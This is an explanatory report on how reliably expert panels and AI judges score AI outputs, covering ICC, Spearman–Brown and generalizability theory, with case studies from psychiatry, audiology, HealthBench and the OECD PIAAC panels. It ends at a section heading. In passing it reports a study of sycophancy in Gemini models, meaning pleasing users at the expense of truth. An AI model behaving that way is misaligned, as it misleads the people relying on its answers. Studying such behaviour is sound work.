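The choice between the single-judge coefficient and the coefficient for the mean depends on how many judges will mark each item after the reliability study. Ten Hove and colleagues give the example of an instrument for rating how well trainee clinicians talk to patients about future care. Two judges marked each trainee in the validation study, but only one would do so in practice, so the single-judge coefficient is the right one. It is also the right one for an AI developer who has three doctors try out a marking scheme on a sample of answers and then assigns one doctor to each answer. Quoting the coefficient for the three-doctor mean would overstate the reliability of the marks the developer later collects.

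Organisers must also decide whether their claim is about these judges only or about judges in general. If the panel stands for a wider pool of experts, the judges' individual views count as error, because other experts would have held different views. If these judges are the only ones of interest, their individual views are part of what the average score is meant to measure, and only chance counts as error. The second choice can make a coefficient look much better. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated marks from three AI models, treating the three as the only judges of interest raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98.

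One round of marking can't separate judges' particular views from chance. In this case, the usual formulas give the same number under both readings, as Koo and Li (2016) note in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. The choice of reading then affects only which claim the number can support.

Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat the judges in a study as the only ones of interest. A panel recruited from whoever was available is still a sample, and a repeat of the study would probably use other people. They apply this even to US Supreme Court justices, because the court's membership changes and other candidates exist. Their argument fits most AI panels, because readers take a published grade as evidence of what experts think. An organiser who claims only that seven named people awarded a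 C can use the narrower version, but still has to show that the same seven would award a C again.

### Cut-offs and the width of the interval

Koo and Li propose the cut-offs that many medical researchers now use. An ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They stress that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability. They apply the labels to the 95% confidence interval rather than to the estimate, so an ICC of 0.93 with an interval from 0.88 to 0.97 counts as "good to excellent".

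The interval around a reliability estimate is often too wide to support a single label. In Shrout and Fleiss's table, the consistency of one judge is 0.71, but their formula gives an interval from 0.34 to 0.95, which covers all four labels. The interval for agreement runs from 0.02 to 0.76. The cut-offs are also the same however many judges a score is based on. Switching from one judge to the mean of four moves the same marks from "moderate" (0.71) to "excellent" (0.91), so a label means little unless it is reported with the version of the coefficient used.

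Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and three judges. Three is a bare minimum for agreement, because the analyst has to use the few judges on the panel to estimate how much judges in general differ in severity. Even if severities followed a bell curve and nothing else disturbed the marks, the 95% interval for the variance of severity would run from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate with three judges, and from 0.4 to about 5 times with seven. With three judges, a single judge's agreement, estimated at 0.50, could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.79, even if the variance between P, Q and R were known to be exactly 1.

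### The Spearman–Brown formula

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of its parts. They had test questions in mind, but the formula also works for judges.

Let Q be the variance between items and E the error variance of one judge. One judge's reliability is ρ = Q / (Q + E). Averaging k judges leaves Q alone, because every judge marks the same items, and divides E by k, because independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of the average is therefore

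ρₖ = Q / (Q + E/k)

From the definition of ρ, E = Q(1 − ρ)/ρ. Substituting this and cancelling Q gives

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Solving for k gives the number of judges that a target reliability ρ* requires:

k = ρ*(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − ρ*))

For a target of 0.80 this simplifies to 4(1 − ρ)/ρ, and for 0.90 to 9(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The panel of three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies had two single-judge reliabilities, 0.269 and 0.087, which are realistic starting points. At 0.269, the average of three judges has a reliability of 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, and reaching 0.80 would take 4 × 0.731 / 0.269 = 10.9, or 11 judges. At 0.087, reaching 0.80 would take 42 judges.

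| Reliability of one judge | Mean of 3 | Mean of 7 | Judges for 0.80 | Judges for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 42 | 95 |
| 0.269 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 2 | 4 |

Each additional judge improves reliability by less than the last. If a single judge's reliability is 0.269, the first eleven judges bring the reliability of the average score to 0.80, and the next fourteen add only another 0.10. When single-judge reliability is low, a better marking scheme may cost less than hiring more experts. Raising single-judge reliability from 0.087 to 0.269 cuts the panel needed to reach 0.80 from 42 people to 11.

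These numbers are as uncertain as the single-judge reliability used to calculate them. Shrout and Fleiss therefore advise estimating that reliability in a pilot and putting the lower end of its confidence interval into the formula. If a pilot gives 0.269 with an interval that starts at 0.15, a cautious organiser would recruit 23 judges instead of 11.

An average can be reliable even when the individual judges are not. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated the warmth of 15 people. The researcher correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the mean rating but then drew conclusions about how single observers perceive warmth. Solving the formula for a single observer gives a reliability of only 0.23. When a study averages over a panel but draws conclusions about individual judges, Shrout and Fleiss recommend reporting both figures.

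### What more judges cannot repair

The formula holds only if the added judges separate the items as well as those in the pilot and make errors of the same size. Otherwise, a larger panel can do worse. Suppose the variance between items is 1, one judge's error variance is 0.5 and a less experienced judge's is 4. The first judge alone has a reliability of 1/1.5 = 0.67. The plain average of the two judges' scores has an error variance of (0.5 + 4)/4 = 1.125, so its reliability is 1/2.125 = 0.47. An organiser who runs out of specialists and fills the remaining places with generalists can't count on the gains in the table.

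The judges' errors must also be independent, which rules out scores given after a discussion. Ten Hove and colleagues still consider discussion useful when reliability is too low, because it shows where judges disagree.

Averaging also does not remove biases that all the judges share. Suppose true quality contributes 0.8 to the variance of the marks, a shared preference for long answers contributes 0.2, and each judge's own error contributes 1.7. The coefficient includes the shared preference as if it were quality, so one judge has an apparent reliability of 1/2.7 = 0.37, and a hundred judges have 0.98. Yet quality accounts for only 79% of the variance in the hundred-judge average, and adding judges cannot raise that share above 80%. Detecting such a preference requires outside evidence, such as whether scores rise with length among equally correct answers.

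A third limit is the number of tasks. If a panel judges each AI system by its answer to a single question, the average score from a thousand judges would measure the quality of that answer very precisely but reveal little about the system's answers to other questions.

### More judges or more tasks

Generalizability theory accounts for judges and tasks together. When every judge marks every system on every task, the variance in marks has seven sources. Three are the separate effects of systems, tasks and judges. Another three are two-way interactions: systems can rank differently on different tasks, judges can rank the systems differently, and judges can disagree about which tasks deserve higher marks. The seventh combines the three-way interaction with random error.

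A ranking suffers only from the sources that reorder systems. With nₜ tasks and nⱼ judges, the coefficient for relative decisions is

V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × task)/nₜ + V(system × judge)/nⱼ + V(rest)/(nₜnⱼ)]

For absolute decisions, such as a pass mark, the denominator also includes V(task)/nₜ + V(judge)/nⱼ + V(task × judge)/(nₜnⱼ), since hard tasks and strict judges lower every score. Researchers estimate the variances in a pilot called a generalizability study. They then calculate the reliability for different values of nₜ and nⱼ in a decision study.

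In an invented pilot, the variance is 1.0 for systems, 0.8 for system × task, 0.2 for system × judge and 0.8 for the rest. The organiser can collect at most twelve marks per system.

| Judges | Tasks | Relative coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.75 |

With one task, the coefficient cannot exceed 1/1.8 = 0.56, however many judges there are. For a fixed number of marks, the best ratio of tasks to judges is V(system × task) / V(system × judge), which is 4 here. With twelve marks per system, two judges and six tasks come closest to that ratio. Organisers who can recruit twelve experts do better by giving each expert a different task and having that expert mark every system on it. This divides all three error variances by 12 and raises the coefficient to 0.87 with the same number of marks.

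Real studies of people's performance suggest that tasks often matter this much. Peh and colleagues call a large interaction between persons and tasks the most important empirical result from generalizability theory for performance tests. A person's score depends heavily on which tasks they are given, so a dependable score needs many tasks. Whether AI systems are equally uneven will depend on the subject, and a pilot can measure it.

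Kishore's tutorial works through a decision study for AI judges in which each score comes from one model, one wording of the instructions and one run. The data are simulated, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models.

| Wordings | Models | Runs | Marks per answer | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
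| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Repeating the same judge is the least effective way to add ratings. Five runs of one model with one wording give a less reliable average than single runs of three models, because repetition averages out only chance variation and leaves that model's particular scoring tendencies in the score. Repeated runs agree closely, with an alpha of about 0.93, but this agreement does not show that one model is enough.

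Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with real AI judges in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* They had language models score emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10. The noise between two runs of one judge was 0.095, compared with 1.439 between judges from different model families. People are less consistent when they repeat their own scoring, so a second round from the same experts is more useful in a human panel, but it still can't average away an expert's stable views.

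Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) applied the theory to real marks in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Thirty learners of Chinese each wrote two stories and two email replies, and two trained people and seven AI models scored all 120 texts. The human judges gave more reliable scores overall, and combining human and AI marks improved reliability. Song and colleagues treated the individual tasks and the judges as samples from larger pools, but treated the two types of task as fixed because every version of the exam would contain both. Organisers of an AI panel must also decide whether to treat their tasks as fixed or as a sample. If a benchmark will always consist of the same twenty questions, the choice of questions adds no error to the score on that benchmark, but it does add error when someone reads the score as a measure of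 general medical competence.

### When the items are nearly equal

Koo and Li point out that a low ICC can reflect a lack of variety among the items instead of poor judging, because even a little error then makes up most of the variance.

Most people would call it close marking if each judge's scores varied around an item's quality with a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. The error variance would then be 0.25, whichever systems the panel scored.

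| Standard deviation of quality | Reliability, one judge | Reliability, mean of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The judges are equally precise in every row. If the variance in quality among the systems of interest is r times the variance in the original study, a published reliability of ρ becomes rρ / (rρ + 1 − ρ). For example, a panel with a reliability of 0.80 across a wide field has a reliability of only 0.50 among leading systems with a quarter of the variance in quality. This assumes that judges make errors of the same size in the narrower field, which may be optimistic if the remaining differences are subtle.

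When items are very similar, the estimate can fall below zero. This happens when the mean square for items is smaller than the residual mean square. A true share of variance can't be negative, so Liljequist and colleagues treat a negative value as an unlucky estimate, which is most likely when there are few items.

Readers need the error in scale points, as well as the ratio, to tell imprecise judges from similar items. Ten Hove and colleagues ask researchers to publish all the variance components for a similar reason. They add that the standard error of measurement may be more informative than any reliability coefficient for absolute decisions. It is calculated by dividing the error variance by the number of judges and taking the square root. In every row of the table above, it is 0.5 points for one judge and 0.29 for the mean of three.

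The standard error also shows how well a panel can tell two systems apart. If errors follow a bell curve, three such judges have a 99% chance of putting two systems in the right order when their true quality differs by a full point. When the difference is 0.2 points, the chance drops to 69%, and raising it to 95% would take 34 judges.

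## How closely do experts agree when they rate what AI systems write?

Agreement among experts who rate AI output ranges from almost none to very strong. The best documented case of poor agreement comes from Jafari and colleagues, who published their three psychiatrists' ratings, the full instructions and excerpts from interviews. Readers can therefore check the conclusions, two of which the evidence does not support.

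### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from invented users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The messages varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. One user says outright that their drinking has got much worse, while another mentions only that their after-work routine has become more "elaborate". GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

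The three psychiatrists had 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience. They began with a 90-minute calibration session, in which they went through the scales, marked practice answers and discussed their differences. Each then marked all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them, scoring eight categories from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Category | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C | ICC, one judge | Alpha |
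|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Harm: how likely | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Harm: how serious | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
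| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

This version of the ICC counts differences in strictness between raters as error. Every value is below 0.40, the usual limit for "poor" in the scheme the researchers chose. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the range only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The researchers also report a pooled ICC of 0.269, higher than the ICC for six of the eight categories. Pooling probably overstates the panel's agreement, because it treats the general gap between high marks for harmlessness and low marks for boundaries as a difference between items. The simple average of the eight ICCs is 0.21.

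The researchers measured disagreement among the psychiatrists as the average distance of an answer's three marks from their mean. Marks of 3, 4 and 5, for example, would give 0.67. Disagreement was 0.60 for answers to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.56 for delusions, and was lowest for ADHD, at 0.46. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

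The psychiatrists disagreed throughout, and somewhat more in the most dangerous cases. Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox, since safety rules are clearer for suicide than for ADHD, and suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different amounts of risk. The pattern is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is 0.14 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

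### Opposed rankings or different strictness?

The boundaries category covers whether an answer makes clear what an AI cannot do and when the user should see a professional. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2, while Psychiatrist A used only 3, 4 and 5. The researchers concluded from the alpha of −0.203 that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, others systematically scored it low.

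A large difference in strictness between judges can make alpha negative by itself, and the ICC in the same row suggests that this happened. That ICC is slightly positive, which is possible only if the judges' marks tend to rise and fall together, averaged over the three pairs of judges. So the panel as a whole did not rank the answers in opposite orders, although one pair might have.

If B's marks varied as much as A's, differences in strictness made up about two-thirds of the variance in this category, by a rough calculation. The three averages, 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, have a variance of 0.82, while A's marks have a variance of about 0.5 from answer to answer and C's about 0.2. On the same assumption, an alpha based on squared differences would be about −0.18, close to the published value. Consistency, which ignores strictness, would be about 0.27. Without the differences in strictness, the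 boundaries category would no longer stand out as the worst.

The researchers also point out that when judge A gave a 4, judge C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C also gave a 2 to 89% of the answers that A marked 3 or 5. Because C gave nearly every answer the same mark, C's ratings neither confirm nor reverse any other judge's ranking.

Differences in strictness between judges still matter a lot. If a developer released only answers rated 3 or higher for boundaries, judge A would let through all 360 and judge C at most 28.

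### What the psychiatrists meant

The paper's conclusion about harm also fails. Jafari and colleagues describe C as the judge who was most demanding on quality and saw the most danger, because C gave the highest marks on the two harm scales. But in the appendix, a 1 for seriousness means likely death or irreversible harm and a 5 means no foreseeable harm, and the methods section says 5 is the best mark in every category. C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 therefore mean that C saw the least harm of the three judges, while B was the strictest on harm.

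C seems to have found the answers seldom dangerous but often inadequate, which fits C's comment in the interview that the harm was often a missed opportunity to point someone towards help. No single correction for strictness would work for this panel, because an organiser would have to raise C's marks for boundaries and lower them for harm.

The interviews took place after the marking and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that did no harm. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. C stressed the user's cultural background and how little information an AI has about it. On boundaries, C gave a high mark only if the answer included an explicit statement that it came from an AI and not from a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional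 help and did not pose as therapy.

The rubric accounts for some of the psychiatrists' disagreement, which the researchers attribute to incompatible philosophies that better measurement could not reconcile. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". An answer with no disclaimer that avoids diagnosis and recommends seeing a doctor matches half of each description. C apparently based the score on the missing disclaimer and A on the recommendation. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and the referral would probably have brought their scores much closer. The psychiatrists could still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters, but that dispute would have been narrower and easier to see.

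No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so there is no way to tell how much of the remaining disagreement would have persisted if they had rated the answers again a month later. C's run of 2s is very unlikely to be chance, but the disagreement in the other categories may or may not be. The psychiatrists may not have judged all eight categories separately. Ratings of how serious and how likely the harm was had a correlation of 0.91, and B's ratings of empathy and boundaries, which are nominally quite different, had a correlation of 0.90.

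Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession. The researchers chose these three to differ in specialty and outlook, so each outlook has only one representative, and the data cannot separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. All three trained in the United States. The interval around the pooled ICC, 0.245 to 0.293, is narrow because there were many answers, and it does not show how closely three other psychiatrists would have agreed. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask for replication.

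Poor agreement in psychiatry also predates chatbots. In field trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, clinicians agreed on diagnoses of major depression with a kappa of only 0.28.

### A panel that agreed better, and what happens when a judge leaves

Audiologists who judged consultations about hearing loss agreed much better. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists on 58 simulated cases, in which another AI played the patient. Four other audiologists judged the transcripts without knowing which came from the AI, with two marking each transcript on 21 items covering history-taking, communication, and diagnosis and treatment. The ICC for the overall score was 0.57 for one judge and 0.73 for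 the average of two. The AI system scored higher in every case, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale.

The researchers ran a leave-one-judge-out check, recalculating the result with each judge removed in turn to make sure no single judge had produced it. The AI's lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points. Each of the four judges also preferred the AI individually, though they disagreed widely about how much better it was, with margins from 0.64 to 2.34.

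A second finding held up much less well in the same check. The AI's lead was almost twice as large in Chinese cases (1.75 points) as in English ones (0.91). The judge with the margin of 2.34 had marked only Chinese consultations, and leaving that judge out cut the Chinese lead to about 1.3, removing roughly half of the apparent difference between the languages. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this judge was unusually severe on the human audiologists or, as a native speaker, more sensitive to real faults.

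Any panel that publishes its marks can be checked by leaving out one judge and recalculating the average, and the result often depends more heavily on individual judges. The psychiatrists' average for boundaries was 3.16 on a five-point scale. It would be 3.68 without C and about 2.83 without A, so the score varies by up to 0.85 points depending on which two of the three psychiatrists are counted. A large panel can be far less sensitive. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians from their data on 186 physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

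Removing judges cannot expose a mistake that they all share. The developers had used the audiologists' rubric to improve the AI system, so the system was in effect prepared for the test, and all four judges rewarded it for the same behaviour. The check is also weak evidence of what a smaller panel would have found. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four AI models and used the same four as judges. Dropping any one judge left the ranking unchanged, but GPT-5.5, which the panel ranked third, came second when it was the only judge.

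### Two experts and 21 similar reports

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative ICC. In the study, six AI models had to plan and carry out an analysis to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. They produced 9 reports unaided and 12 with access to a package of research procedures. Two experts scored all 21 reports from 1 to 7 without knowing how the models had produced them.

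The reports written with the package scored 5.50 on average, and the others scored 5.11. The ICC was −0.15 for a single expert's scores and −0.36 for the average of the two experts' scores. A difference in strictness between the experts cannot make this version of the ICC negative, so their scores moved slightly in opposite directions. With only 21 reports, this could easily be due to chance.

Yet the two experts' marks for a report differed by only 0.67 points on average, on a seven-point scale. The reports' average marks were also close together, with a standard deviation of about half a point, so even modest differences between the experts obscured the differences between the reports. Yao and colleagues warn that the package's advantage of 0.39 points is smaller than the experts' typical disagreement. That comparison makes their result look a little weaker than it is, because errors in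 single marks partly cancel over 21 reports. The better reason for caution is that the interval around the advantage runs from −0.04 to 0.90, which includes zero.

### Written standards for news sources

Agreement was highest among people who applied written standards to narrow questions. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior experts about how they assess AI answers on news and politics, and turned their reasoning into rules. Two other experts, who had not helped write the rules, then applied them independently. They sorted cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and noted whether a state controlled the outlet. They also judged whether each answer as a whole was politically neutral and, if not, which way it leaned.

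| Question | Possible marks | Alpha, first set | Alpha, test set | Interval, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 6 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| State-controlled? | 2 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Neutral? | 2 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Political lean | 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |

State-controlled outlets were rare in the test set, so a few disputed sources could lower alpha a lot. Goldfarb and colleagues say agreement on political lean was low because raters had three labels to choose from rather than two. The number of labels cannot fully explain the low agreement, because the question with six labels has the highest alpha on the test set. Raters can more easily establish whether a source is a journal or a newspaper than whether an answer leans left.

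These figures measure agreement on rules that the team had already revised. Whenever alpha falls below 0.67, the team looks for ambiguities and rewrites the standard. This is a sensible way to build an instrument, but agreement will be higher than it would be among experts using a rubric for the first time. The team gives no figures from before the revisions, so readers can't tell how much the revisions helped.

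### A kappa of 0.71 withdrawn

A published agreement figure can also depend on which judges the researcher kept. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) studied sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, meaning their tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. Five people marked 73 answers to check an AI judge. They were Keough himself, relatives and acquaintances, not experts.

In the first version of his paper, Keough reported a kappa of 0.71 among three judges and took this as a sign that the concept was well defined. He has since withdrawn the figure because he could not reproduce it from the data. It seems to have come from an early draft, which covered 18 answers and three judges chosen after he had excluded a fourth who agreed with no one. Across all ten pairs of judges, kappa is 0.52 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.21 for ratings from 1 to 5.

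Excluding a judge for low agreement with the others automatically raises the measured agreement. A leave-one-judge-out check avoids this problem because the researcher removes each judge in turn and reports every result. Keough also warns that judges who agree on the yes-or-no verdict may not agree on the graded scores, which are the paper's subject.

### Physicians and other professionals

In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations, physicians judge whether an answer meets a stated criterion, yes or no. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, its creators reported that physicians agreed with each other 55 to 75% of the time. The low end is only slightly above the 50% expected if physicians answered by tossing a coin.

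Afrasyab also used a yes-or-no mark in a test that deleted the second half of a user's last message. The mark recorded whether the AI's answer acknowledged that information was missing or gave a confident answer anyway. Two independent clinicians judged 50 answers and agreed on 74% of them (kappa 0.47). One found 52% of the answers appropriate and the other 70%. Afrasyab, who is a physician, agreed with the first clinician on 94% (kappa 0.88) but with the second on only 80%. If the study had used only Afrasyab and the first clinician, its criterion would have looked nearly unambiguous.

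The test material was part of the problem. The 50 answers were replies to 33 shortened messages. By Afrasyab's own count, 14 of these messages could still be answered as they stood, and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help, for which caution about missing medical facts makes little sense.

The broadest panel covers 44 occupations, from nursing to law. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabelled work, such as reports or spreadsheets, that AI models and human experts had produced for the same assignment. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Pairs of professionals agreed on 71% of comparisons. If ties were rare and each side won equally often, they would agree on half of the comparisons by chance, and kappa would be about 0.42.

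Asking judges to compare two reports, rather than mark each one, removes differences in strictness, because a strict judge and a lenient judge can both say which is better. Judges in GDPval still disagreed considerably about the order. One likely reason is that they had to weigh accuracy against presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly, so two professionals who noticed the same strengths could still choose different winners. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report agreement on accuracy and presentation separately, so their results do not show whether this is the cause.

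### What goes with high and low agreement

Most comparisons between these panels are across separate studies. The psychiatrists and the news experts differed in subject, scale, rubric, number of judges and coefficient, so the gap between an ICC of 0.2 and an alpha of 0.83 cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. There is better evidence for how a few factors affect agreement.

An ICC is lower when the items being rated are similar, which follows from its formula. This helps to explain the low figure for the lung cancer reports and the higher one for the audiologists. In the audiology study, the difference between AI and human consultations alone accounted for about 60% of the variance in the averaged scores. If the ICC covers both kinds of consultation together, as it appears to, the same four judges would probably get a lower figure when comparing several good AI systems. Similarity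 may also have lowered the psychiatrists' figure. Their harm marks averaged about 4.3 out of 5, which suggests that few answers were dangerous enough to stand out.

In Keough's data, agreement within one panel was 0.52 for yes-or-no verdicts but 0.21 for graded marks. Ordinary kappa exaggerates this gap because it treats a 4 against a 5 as complete disagreement. The gap may also be exaggerated because the verdict and the scale measure different things. The paper's AI judge, at least, based its verdict on whether a model had refused a request, while the scale measures how far the model went to please the user.

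*TO-Agents* by Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) shows the first effect. Four people rated pictures of AI-designed phone stands and beams from 1 to 5 for how tree-like they looked. For the beams, kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.22 to 0.32, even though 80 to 98% of their ratings were within one point of each other. Yes-or-no ratings do not guarantee agreement either, as the physicians' ratings show, and they discard information. In Keough's study, for example, the AI judge's verdict accounted for only 29% of the variance in its own sycophancy scores.

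Physicians disagreed most often about answers of middling quality. In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates and in only 1.9% of those that nearly everyone passed. Much of this difference is arithmetic, because judges cannot have disagreed about an answer they all passed. When the researchers estimated quality without the case in question, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

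In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians applied up to 30 yes-or-no criteria to each answer. Many of their worst disagreements were over plausible answers that left something unsaid, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency. One physician credits an implied point, while another wants it stated, much as A and C differed over disclaimers. Pathologists show a similar pattern when no AI is involved. They agreed on 75.3% of breast biopsies overall but on only 48% of those with borderline abnormal cells.

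Experts don't always agree more on factual questions than on evaluative ones. The news experts did agree better on types of sources than on political lean. But the psychiatrists' ICC was lower for correctness (0.204) than for active listening (0.295), though the intervals overlap, and the audiologists' figures were almost identical for history-taking (0.55), communication (0.53), and diagnosis and treatment (0.54). In HealthBench, criteria that called for a value judgment produced more splits, but a model that combined this with the length of the criterion and of the answer explained only about 1% of the variation. A question labelled "correctness" is not necessarily purely factual, because judges of medical correctness still have to evaluate how much an omission matters.

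The evidence that detailed rubrics have large effects comes from AI judges. When *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced general principles for grading health advice with a tree of yes-or-no items, the automated grader's ICC with a panel of six experts rose from 0.291 to 0.876. Goldfarb and colleagues found that an AI judge using the experts' standards reached a kappa of 0.79 with them on spotting bad sources, while two AI systems that had written their own rubrics reached 0.03 and 0.30.

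These results show that a good rubric can pass experts' standards on to an outsider who lacks them, but not that it would make two experts with different standards agree. The closest evidence from people is Chen and Zhang's experiment on word pairs and online comments, in which guidelines from group discussion cut disagreement on the most disputed items by 11 to 22%, a useful but much smaller gain.

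A rubric can also change how judges use the scale. Keough's rubric described only the marks 1, 3 and 5 for some categories, and four AI judges gave a 2 or a 4 for sycophancy in at most 3.3% of their votes, so in practice they used a three-point scale. Nobody has shown that people react as strongly, but an organiser who wants five distinct levels should describe all five.

**Training and calibration.** None of these studies compared judges who had a calibration session with judges who had none. The psychiatrists' low agreement after a 90-minute session shows that calibration does not guarantee agreement, though they might have agreed even less without it. Jafari and colleagues doubt that a longer session would help, because experts who discuss cases until they agree may just be conforming to one another. Measuring agreement on new answers that each expert marks alone would help address this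 risk, but an ambiguous rubric would still need to be clarified.

An organiser can find such problems with little effort by having the judges independently mark about twenty answers after the session, then comparing their averages and their agreement in each category. Psychiatrist C gave nine in ten answers a 2 for boundaries, while Psychiatrist A never went below 3, so twenty answers would almost certainly have revealed the dispute while there were still 340 to mark.

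## Can a panel of experts measure what AI can do, and how fast it improves?

The OECD asked computer scientists to judge whether AI could answer questions that nobody had yet put to it, a harder task than the psychiatrists' marking of answers they could read. It wanted a regular measure of AI's abilities that governments could compare with the skills of their workers, and between 2016 and 2022 it tried several panels and several versions of the instructions. The experts agreed fairly well about literacy but poorly about numeracy, largely because they had different AI systems in mind.

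### A test for adults and an imaginary machine

The questions came from the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which about 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took between 2011 and 2018. It has 57 literacy questions, with tasks such as finding a fact in a newspaper article or on a website, and 56 numeracy questions, many of which use graphs, maps or pictures. The questions range in difficulty from below Level 1 to Level 5. An adult in the middle of a level gets about two-thirds of the questions at that level right.

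In 2016, eleven computer scientists met for two days and rated whether AI could solve each of a set of questions, answering Yes, No or Maybe. Based on their ratings, Elliott (2017) concluded in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* that 62% of workers in OECD countries used the skills tested every day at a level that computers were close to reproducing, and that only 13% used them daily at a higher level.

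Nobody had built a system for this test, so the experts had to decide how much adaptation to assume. They assumed a research team with one year and USD 1 million, which could refine existing techniques but not invent new ones. The scores therefore describe a hypothetical system, and nobody can check them by running it.

A further difficulty with tests written for people is that a low mark for AI in numeracy could reflect poor image recognition. OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* gives the example of a task to count packaged bottles in a picture. Counting is easy for a computer, but the experts gave AI their lowest mark on this question because the packaging made many of the bottles hard for a machine to recognise.

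In late 2021 the OECD repeated the study with eleven experts, six of them from the first panel. This time the experts used a scale in steps of 25 points, from 0% for a firm No through 50% for "Maybe" to 100% for a firm Yes. They could also answer "Don't know", which leaves an empty cell in the rating table. The percentages combine a verdict with the expert's confidence in it, so an expert who was sure AI would fail chose 0%, and one who thought it would probably fail chose 25%.

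The OECD collected these marks with a modified Delphi procedure. In the classical version, experts mark alone and anonymously, see a summary of the group's marks, and revise their own, repeating this until they converge. Anonymity keeps a forceful colleague from swaying the rest. The OECD allowed more conversation because no single expert can know every relevant AI system. The experts had two weeks to complete an online survey and could write to one another during that time. Ten days later they met online for four hours, each with a sheet showing their own marks beside the group's average, and discussed the questions that had divided them most. They could then revise their marks, but none of the eleven did.

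Baret and colleagues report that experts often explained during the meeting how they would now change their marks, but that there were so many questions that pressing them for a second round of marking was impractical. The published numbers therefore reflect the experts' views before the discussion, and their later views are recorded only in words.

### Three ways of counting the votes

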